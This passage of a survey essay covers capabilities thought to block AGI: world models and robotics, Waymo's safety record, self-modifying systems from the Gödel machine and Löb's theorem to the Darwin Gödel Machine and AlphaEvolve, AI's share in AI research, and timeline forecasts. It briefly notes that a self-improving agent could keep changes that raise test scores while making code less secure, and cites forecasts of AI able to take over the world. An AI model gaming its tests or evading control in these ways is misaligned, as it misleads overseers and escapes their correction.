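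Meta's video model V-JEPA had scored 98 percent on an older, simpler set of such videos. It had evidently learned something about objects, but not enough to handle moving cameras and cluttered scenes.

### Self-driving cars

Driving is the physical task on which machines have the longest public record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

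This is strong evidence that machines can act safely in the physical world. But driving is an unusually favorable case. A car has to steer, accelerate and brake, and mainly has to avoid touching anything, while a kitchen robot has to touch things constantly and with the right force. A car can also often slow down or stop when its predictions are uncertain, so it can correct many errors before they do harm.

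The failures came in unusual situations. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The problem was more in understanding why the patrol cars were there than in seeing them. Such cases are rare, so a crash rate averaged over millions of ordinary miles reveals little about them. Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

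### Learning from video or from more robots

Yann LeCun thinks robots need a different kind of learning. He argues that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because years of watching the world have taught them how objects behave. He estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and so has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes (16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 2,000,000 bytes per second). That is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

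LeCun therefore wants machines to learn a world model, an internal model from which a system can predict the results of actions, mainly by watching video. The theorems about capable agents imply that such a model exists in some form, but not how to learn one. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA:

1. An encoder turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers that summarizes it.
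2. A predictor uses this summary to predict the summary of a hidden part.
3. Training reduces the difference between the predicted summary and the real one.

The system never has to predict individual pixels, so it can ignore details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. However, the encoder could give every video the same summary, which would make the predictions always correct but useless. Meta's versions prevent this by computing the summary to be predicted with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

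V-JEPA 2 (2025), by Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta, tested the idea on robots. After training on more than a million hours of video, the model learned what a robot arm's movements do from only 62 hours of robot recordings. To act, it compares many possible sequences of movements, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal, makes the first movement, and plans again. In two laboratories that were not in its training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80 percent of the time, and a box 65 percent of the time. Octo, a robot model that learned by imitation, succeeded 15 percent of the time with the cup and 10 percent with the box.

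This is a promising result on simple tasks. People had to supply pictures of the intermediate goals, so the model did not do its own hierarchical planning, a problem LeCun regards as largely unsolved. Small prediction errors also grow the further ahead the model looks, because each prediction becomes an input to the next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes several remedies, such as estimating how uncertain each prediction is and returning often to sensor data. V-JEPA 2 does the latter when it replans after each movement.

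Supporters of existing methods answer that robots have had too little experience. The results from 100 homes support this, and companies are now collecting much more data. The start-up Generalist AI announced in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects, and that its models improved predictably as the amount grew. But 270,000 hours is about 17 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and four-year-olds are still better with their hands than robots. Either evolution gives children a large head start, as Moravec thought, or they learn more from each hour, as LeCun thinks.

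The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since π0.5 also learned from web images before it learned to do chores. To test which side is right, researchers could give several models the same robot recordings and vary only how much video each had learned to predict beforehand. If LeCun is right, the models trained on more video should need far fewer recordings to handle unfamiliar objects. Comparing V-JEPA 2 with Octo doesn't settle this, because they also differ in how they choose their movements.

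### Does general intelligence need a body?

Some researchers think a mind has to learn through a body. In a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, one kitten walked around a drum and pulled another along in a basket, so that both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to use sight to guide its paws, although the other caught up after a few days of moving freely. Moving therefore matters for learning to coordinate sight and movement. The experiment is much weaker evidence that reasoning depends on moving, and people born unable to use their limbs grow up with normal intelligence.

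Those people do have senses and can influence what happens around them, so they don't show that a mind could develop from text alone. Language models are better evidence, because they learned mathematics and programming without a body. This rules out the claim that abstract thought always depends on one. They may still lack some everyday knowledge that people get from handling things.

Whether AGI must be able to *control* a body depends on the definition. A system with no body could get a full score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but it would struggle to meet Nilsson's standard of learning most paid work, since much of that work, such as nursing and plumbing, requires hands.

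## Self-modification

A machine that can do a week of programming can also work on its own program. Self-modification means changing one's own parameters, program or learning method, or designing one's successor. These differ greatly in difficulty. A programming assistant that keeps breaking code it hasn't read could respond in any of four ways:

- It could update its own parameters, by turning its mistakes into training examples and training on them.
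- It could rewrite the program around a fixed model, for instance by adding a step that searches the existing code before every edit.
- It could change its learning method, such as how it chooses training examples or how large each parameter update is.
- It could design a successor, a new network with a different architecture or different training data.

Ordinary machine learning includes limited forms of self-modification. As *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out, developers often let a program search for the best training settings while the surrounding framework stays fixed. More ambitious systems differ mainly in how much they may change and how they decide whether a change is an improvement.

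### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a system that may change any part of its software, but only after proving that the change will help. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. The machine works as follows:

1. It starts with an initial program that has two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher.
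2. The program also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the environment as far as anyone knows it, and the initial program itself. This isn't circular, since a program can include instructions for printing its own text.
3. A utility function defines what counts as better. Typically it is the expected total reward from the present time *t* to the end of the machine's life, *T*, or *u* = E[*r*(*t*) + … + *r*(*T*)]. Searching for proofs uses up some of that time, so the function takes its cost into account.
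4. The proof searcher looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that running it now has higher utility than continuing with the present program.
5. When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new code, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher. It may even replace the utility function, if the replacement is provably better by the old one.

Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8:00 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than going hungry, so it rewrites only its plan for the evening. In a world where all reward comes from pressing a lever, such an agent might delete its proof searcher because searching for proofs would waste time.

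Under the optimality theorem, any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal" if the axioms are consistent, meaning that making the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. The proof is short because the value of waiting already includes everything the searcher would find later. Suppose the machine has found a rewrite worth 10 points, but would find one worth 15 tomorrow and can make only one of them. If a day's delay loses 1 point, waiting is worth 14, so a machine with true axioms can't prove that it should make the first rewrite today.

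This guarantees less than "globally optimal" suggests, because the machine may never find a rewrite. It has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, and Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The axioms also need to be true, not just consistent, since a robot on a wet floor could prove that it should run if one of its axioms said the floor was dry.

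Finding proofs is also extremely slow. The initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs in proportion to each one's assigned probability, *P*, so it takes roughly 1/*P* times as long as the right program would alone. If that program has 20 instructions, each chosen from 32 options, then *P* is 1/32²⁰ and the search could take more than 10³⁰ times as long. The machine can switch to a faster searcher once it proves that the new one is better, but it has to find that proof with the slow one.

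### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Before replacing its proof searcher, a Gödel machine has to account for the rewrites the new one will make. It generally can't conclude that those rewrites will be good just because the new searcher will prove each one good before making it. That conclusion assumes that whatever the searcher's rules prove is true, and a system generally can't prove this about its own rules.

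Löb's theorem (1955) makes the difficulty precise. Say that a proof system trusts itself about a statement φ if it can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true". *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a system that trusts itself about φ can immediately prove φ. To see why, let *L* be the sentence "if *L* is provable, then φ is true".

1. If the system can prove *L*, it can also prove that *L* is provable, by checking the proof. Together these give a proof of φ.
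2. The system can carry out step 1 itself, so it can prove "if *L* is provable, then φ is provable".
3. Self-trust turns this into "if *L* is provable, then φ is true". That is *L*, so the system has now proved *L*.
4. By step 1, it can therefore prove φ.

Suppose a machine could prove, for every bridge, that if the machine's rules yield a proof that the bridge is safe, then the bridge is safe. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that every bridge is safe, including the unsafe ones.

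Suppose the machine builds a successor that uses the same rules and crosses a bridge only after proving it safe. The first machine can't prove that the successor will cross only safe bridges unless it can itself prove the safety of each bridge the successor might cross. But the point of building a more capable successor is to leave such decisions to it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem, now known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

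Some self-modifications don't require a machine to trust its own rules in general. For example, it may be able to prove that a new subroutine gives the same results as the old one in half the time.

Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle. One is to give the successor weaker rules, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is trustworthy, but each generation may then be weaker than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next without their rules falling below a chosen strength. It also suggests restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

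Another approach is to change the logic. The proof of Löb's theorem uses standard assumptions, including that if a system can prove a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.

A third approach replaces certainty with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that has a kind of self-trust. Roughly, the reasoner gives a statement a probability of at least 90 percent, conditional on its future self giving that statement a probability above 90 percent. This holds only approximately and in the long run.

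Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, used probabilities to prove that certain agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. Among other strong assumptions, their results require that success depends only on an agent's outward behavior and that its separate decisions don't work against each other. The second assumption fails in a game where an agent chooses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If the agent assigns probability *q* to its other choice being green, it expects 10*q* dollars from green and 5(1 − *q*) from red. Red therefore looks better whenever *q* is below one third, and the agent would gain by modifying itself to choose green. Demski and colleagues admit that assuming such cases away doesn't explain how an agent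 could justify trusting itself.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. The obstacle may also matter little in practice. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observed that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning rather than logic, and language models have since made that point much stronger. Nobody can state axioms that would let a language model prove that a change to its own program will help.

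### From proof to testing

A system can instead make a change and test the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applies this to programming agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model tools and instructions. The system changes only the Python program, and it keeps an archive of earlier agents. Each round has four steps:

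1. Choose a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of offspring it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. Have the parent examine records of its own test results, propose one new feature, and add that feature to a copy of its code.
3. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and test the most promising agents on up to 200 in total.
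4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents improved through sensible engineering changes, such as replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, and making several attempts and picking the best.

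The starting agent was deliberately simple, so much of the gain came from reinventing things that human programmers had already built. The best agent was about as good as the leading open-source one on SWE-bench and much better than Aider, a human-designed agent, on Polyglot. It also did well on tests not used to select it. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 19 percent for the starting agent with the same model.

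A repeat of the experiment tested whether self-modification mattered by having the original agent make all the changes. Progress soon slowed, which suggests that better agents also made better changes. Progress was also worse without the archive, since one bad change could then hold back everything after it. The best agent's ancestry included two changes that temporarily lowered the score.

The language model, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents all stayed fixed. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The method assumes that an agent that is better at programming tasks is better at improving itself. The system can only select for what its tests measure, so it would keep a change that raises the score but makes the program less secure.

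Useless changes can also pass a test by luck. If a system tries 100 of them and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, about five will pass. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, therefore limit the risk of error over the whole series of changes. A simple way to do this would be to allow each of the 100 changes only a 0.05 percent chance of passing if it is useless, which would keep the chance of accepting any useless change below 5 percent. However, a stricter test takes more resources and rejects more real improvements.

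Later systems have relaxed some of the restrictions on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Because the highest-scoring agent isn't always the best parent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes, rates agents by how well their descendants do. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task to decide what to change, whereas earlier systems usually relied on one agent's failure. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the method beyond programming and makes the procedure for proposing improvements editable too, which comes closer to changing the learning method itself. *HELIX* (2026) improves the model and its surrounding program together.

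### A model that writes its own training data

SEAL changes a model's parameters but not the program. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a small model a passage and asked it to list the passage's implications. They trained the model on its own list, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. The model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to write lists like those that had led to the best answers. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly after two rounds of this.

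| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own list, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's own list, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

When the model learned one passage at a time, about half of the improvement came from having such a list, and the rest came from learning to write better ones. Lists from the larger GPT-4.1 worked nearly as well, so the model gained little from writing its own in that case. It gained more when it learned 200 passages together.

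In a second experiment, a model chose how to vary its training examples and how fast to learn from them before attempting puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Its success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 percent after reinforcement learning. But there were only eight test puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had chosen ones they knew the model could solve with settings that people had already found.

People also supplied the questions and answers that determined the reward, and the method of updating the parameters stayed fixed. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model could in principle write any code to update itself, but that the number of possibilities would make searching them hard. Testing a single list took 30 to 45 seconds because it required training and testing a copy of the model. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

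### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve improves other programs, but some of those programs help to train its successors. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the system's two main parts as a language model that alters the better programs in a collection and an evaluator, which the user usually supplies, that scores the results. High-scoring programs become the starting points for further changes.

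Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, which dated from 1969. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centers, which recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. Most relevant here, it sped up a heavily used calculation in the training of Gemini, the language model AlphaEvolve runs on, by 23 percent.

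That speed-up reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1 percent. The calculation must therefore have taken about 5 percent of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. To keep shortening training, AlphaEvolve has to find improvements in many parts of the process. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports wider use a year later, including as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. But people still choose the problems and supply the evaluators. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on Google's models.

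### AI's part in building AI

AI companies now use their models throughout the development of new ones. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that, according to a securities filing, each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may share Claude's blind spots.

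More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Suppose half of a project's time goes into writing code and half into waiting for experiments. If coding becomes 45 times as fast, the project takes 0.5/45 + 0.5 = 0.51 of its former time, so it finishes only about twice as fast. The extra code may also be less valuable than the code people used to write by hand.

This could help explain why Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one unusually good model to more computing power and investment. The following month, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini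 releases*, The News International, 2026). The situation may have changed in those weeks, but the October report rests on measurements, and "a major factor" is too vague to compare with them.

The strongest sign of a speed-up comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which records how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, so something other than the usual growth in size has probably improved. AI's help with research is a plausible cause. But the test text was all OpenAI's own code, and the same curve would result if OpenAI's researchers had made an important discovery themselves. To separate these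 two causes, a company could give some research teams its newest models and others last year's, and compare how far each team gets with the same computing power.

### Does general intelligence need self-modification?

One argument that general intelligence requires self-modification is that a system with a fixed learning method keeps whatever weaknesses its designers left in it. Schmidhuber complained that conventional learning programs need people to invent better methods for them. A system that depends on engineers whenever its learning method fails is arguably less general than the engineers.

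The best argument that general intelligence doesn't require self-modification is that people are generally intelligent and have never redesigned their brains. Learning does change the connections between a person's neurons, but nobody chooses those changes one by one or alters the rules that govern them. Schmidhuber asked whether humans are a kind of Gödel machine and answered, "We do not know. We think they better be."

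People do change their methods and tools, however. A student who learns to test herself instead of rereading her notes has improved how she learns, and writing, algebra and calculators let people solve problems that their ancestors couldn't. A machine can do the same without access to its own code. Ordinary computers run new programs on unchanged hardware, and a language model with fixed parameters can write down a better procedure and follow it next time. General intelligence therefore seems to require the ability to notice that a method is failing and adopt another, but not the ability to rewrite the underlying system. Whether the parameters have to change is the same question raised in the dispute about continual learning. Even if they do, a system could update its parameters without controlling how they change.

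Deeper self-modification may matter more for speed. A procedure written into a program usually runs faster than one a model has to read and follow each time. But *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a change is an improvement from proving that it brings a new class of tasks within reach. A system could become a thousand times faster and still do only the tasks it could eventually have done before.

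How much self-modification speeds up AI development depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If the first successor takes a year to develop and each generation halves the time needed for the next, the eleventh would take about nine hours, though the time needed for training and experiments would probably limit the speedup long before that. If each generation reduces the time by only 1 percent, the eleventh would still take almost 11 months.

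Whether an AGI could design AI systems depends on how AGI is defined. Most people can't design one, so a machine could match a typical adult without having that ability. But if AGI must be able to do every kind of intellectual work that people do, it must be able to do AI research. It would then have the ability to design its own successor, whether or not it was allowed to.

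## Which capability is hardest

Researchers disagree about which of these capabilities will be hardest to build, partly because they mean different things by "hard". At least five measures are in use, and they rank the capabilities differently:

- Worst-case computation is how fast the number of steps grows in the most difficult cases. By this measure, planning ranks above discovering causes.
- Data is how much experience a system needs. Physical skill ranks near the top, since even huge collections of recordings have not given robots a child's dexterity.
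- Years of research so far also puts planning near the top. Researchers wrote planning programs in the 1950s, but catastrophic forgetting got its name only in 1989.
- Evolutionary time, on Moravec's reasoning, makes the oldest abilities the hardest to copy. Sight and movement rank high, but so does learning from experience, which even sea slugs do.
- Expert judgment has lately favored continual learning, with models of the physical world as its main rival.

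The time researchers have already spent on a problem is a poor guide to how much longer it will take. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years when Claude helped to prove it. The time a capability took to evolve is also an uncertain guide, because engineers can use solutions that evolution never found, such as the wheel.

### Planning, causal graphs and the worst case

In classical planning, the planner knows the exact starting situation and every action has a fixed effect. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan reaches a given goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It contains all of NP and probably much more.

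Solutions to NP problems are quick to check, but a plan can be too long even to read. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At one move a second, 64 discs would take about 585 billion years.

Discovering causes also means searching a huge number of possibilities. There are 25 possible causal graphs without loops for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. David Chickering, David Heckerman and Christopher Meek proved in 2004 that, even with plentiful data, finding the graph that best fits the data is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

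By the same measure, however, chess is at least as hard as planning. On boards of unlimited size, it is among the hardest problems in a class that contains all of PSPACE, yet programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses chess and Go to answer the argument that computational complexity will keep AI weak. Learning is also hard in theory. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that deciding whether a three-unit network can fit a set of examples is NP-complete, but developers now train networks with billions of parameters.

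These theorems concern methods that give an exact answer in every case, and a system can be useful without doing that. For example, the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Yet researchers have found the exact answer for a set of 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length.

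People face the same limits. Nobody can compare 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, but people manage because everyday plans are short and most things don't affect most other things. To match them, a machine only needs shortcuts as good as theirs. Complexity still limits what speed alone can achieve. If each extra variable doubles the work, a machine 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more variables in the same time, compared with about 32 times as many if the work grows with the square of the number of variables.

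### Khoja and Hiscott's grading

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) covers the domains in which GPT-5 lost many points and rates the difficulty of each gap by the size of the advance needed to close it. Adam Khoja also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. The advance could be routine research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a "paradigm shift" on the scale of pretrained transformers. Khoja and Hiscott thought that probably none of the gaps would require a paradigm shift.

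| Gap | Advance needed | Main reason given in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | Routine | Scores on part of a spatial test, SPACE, rose from 43.8 to 70.8 percent in 15 months; people average 88.9 |
| Predicting how objects behave | Routine | General progress tends to raise many scores at once |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Routine | Models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when they got the problems as text |
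| Hearing | Routine | Large companies may have given it low priority, and a start-up was ahead of them |
| Speed | Routine | Known methods made models faster every year |
| Working memory for images and sound | Routine | Scores on a test of spatial memory, MindCube, rose from 38.8 to 59.7 percent |
| Inventing facts | Routine | Anthropic's models did it far less often than OpenAI's |
| Lasting memory | Standard breakthrough | Models stay frozen after training, but companies had ideas close to existing methods |

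Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 out of 100 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Each of the ten domains is worth ten points, so a total above 95 requires more than five points in every domain. The forecast therefore implies at least a 50 percent chance that a model will earn more than half the points for lasting memory by the end of 2028.

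The conclusion about reasoning has held up best. Thirteen months later, models had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-2. Khoja and Hiscott also suspected that models' remaining mistakes on visual puzzles came from errors in perception rather than reasoning. The box game that Haznitrama and colleagues gave to GPT-5 supports this, since the model did far better when it also received the same information as text.

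Vision has improved but is not clearly solved. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Leading models' scores on CAPTCHAs still fell sharply when researchers made the puzzles harder. The evidence since 2025 on predicting how objects behave comes mostly from robots, whose progress also depends on how well they control their hands.

Models also still invent facts. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that he expects at least one blatant error in an hour's conversation with a leading model, plus others that a nonspecialist can't detect. This is one user's impression, but it suggests that routine engineering had not yet solved the problem. The verdicts on hearing, speed and working memory are harder to check because Hendrycks and colleagues have published no scores for newer models.

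Lasting memory remains unsolved. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) quotes Hassabis saying in January that the problem "has not been cracked yet", and developers still release models whose weights are frozen. This fits the prediction that routine work would not be enough, but it would also fit a prediction that the problem needs a paradigm shift, because nobody can tell how large a missing idea is before someone has it.

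### Five candidates

Hassabis expects that AGI will need "one or two more big breakthroughs", and he lists continual learning first among the likely ones. He argues that intelligence is the ability to learn in any domain, that a frozen model can't change itself by learning, and that the methods that let AlphaZero improve through play may not work outside games. The first premise is the most doubtful. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests. He also needed care for the rest of his life. His case suggests that a mind can reason well without forming new lasting memories, but that it could not do most jobs.

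Yann LeCun thinks the main thing AI lacks is a model of the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta and raised about $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds such models. LeCun argues that intelligent action requires predicting how the world will respond, that children learn to do this by watching, and that text contains too little of what they see. In an April lecture, he said that AI systems fool people into thinking the systems are smart because they handle language well (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

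Hassabis accepts the first premise and calls world models essential for AGI, but he is sure that large models like today's will be a key component. He thinks Google's video generator, Veo, already has some intuitive grasp of how liquids and objects behave. LeCun's comparison of data also has a weakness, because people born blind receive none of the visual data he counts yet grow up with normal intelligence. They do touch things and move around, so some physical experience may still be necessary.

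Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given two different answers. In 2023 he said that if the economic effects of language models were disappointing, the reason would be poor reliability, though he didn't expect the effects to disappoint. By late 2025 he thought the most fundamental problem was that models generalize much worse than people do.

The case for generalization as the hardest capability is that people learn from a few examples, models need far more, and many jobs supply only a few. DeepMind's AlphaStar studied 971,000 recorded games of *StarCraft II* before it practiced against itself. At ten minutes a game, that is about 18 years of continuous play. The objection is that someone who learns a video game in an afternoon has already spent years learning to see, aim and plan, and has a brain that evolution shaped. Pretraining gives models a head start too, and after pretraining,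 GPT-6 Astra learned most ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median person. A fair comparison would have to count all the earlier experience on both sides, which nobody knows how to do.

The argument that reliability is the hardest capability is that real jobs have many steps, errors compound, and an employer can't use a worker whose every result needs checking. METR's time horizons have grown to about a working week, which counts against this argument, but METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Some of the best attempts to measure that gap are odd experiments, including a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

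The causal hierarchy theorem supports ranking causal discovery as the hardest capability, since it shows that observation alone is almost never enough to answer causal questions. But models can also read about experiments or carry out their own, so the remaining obstacle is time, as some experiments take years no matter who designs them. Ord similarly argues that no number of copies of an AI can gain work experience from events that haven't happened yet. These delays limit how quickly machines could surpass human scientists, but they don't prevent machines from catching up, because human scientists have to wait too.

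### Abilities that once looked hardest

Experts have often been wrong about which abilities AI would take longest to match. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go, but it took 19 years. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would need at least several years to solve the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a new math benchmark. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, an even harder set of problems added later.

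Some opinions have changed within months. According to Wiblin (2026), the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Early in 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* listed tasks at which AI was worse than almost all humans, including simple web navigation and managing anything that takes more than a couple of days. By November, models could finish software tasks that take a person a week, but Todd's example, organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom, is messier than software.

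Experts have also underestimated how hard a capability would be to build. In 1966 Seymour Papert planned for a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer, but that work took decades.

The choice of test can make an ability look harder than it is. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam, and the organizers rejected every question that a leading model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and OpenAI's o1 scored 8 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 percent with tools.

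Selecting questions this way distorts both the first scores and the later gains. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, a model answers 800 correctly, and the organizers throw those 800 out. The model then scores zero on the remaining 200, although it answered most of the original questions. A second model that is no better overall, but makes its mistakes independently of the first, would score 80 percent on the same 200. Real models share many mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but part of the rise from 2.7 percent must come from the selection.

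Selection can't explain Go, because nobody designed its rules to defeat computers. More likely, people judge difficulty by their own abilities and the methods they know. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general and argue that people can't see their own blind spots. If so, human intuition about what is hard for machines deserves little trust.

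However, the record is also biased toward abilities that can be tested with a clear score, because only those can be publicly shown to have been achieved. Developers can also train models to do well on such tests. Success at Go and FrontierMath is therefore weak evidence that AI will master continual learning or messy work as quickly.

### Forecasts of 2027 and 2038

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, largely bypasses the question of which capability is hardest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if it could have the world's best people. In November 2026, they all thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts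 at virtually all tasks before 2028. If AI becomes that good at research, it can work on continual learning and other gaps itself.

The biggest influence on the forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7, or roughly 2^0.8. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and the same calculation would then put AI's contribution anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4 times.

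Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They are not fully independent, because some rely on what AI companies report about their own work.

The group's forecasts have changed a good deal. In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little change in August. At that point, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration they inferred three months later. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75.

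In July 2026, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that had at least doubled the pace of science. This is a more demanding milestone than replacing a company's researchers, so the two forecasts conflict less than they appear to. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who would still need experience to run a company. He thinks gaining that experience could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. He also doubts that AI can pick out interesting mathematical questions or create new theories. Even so, he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

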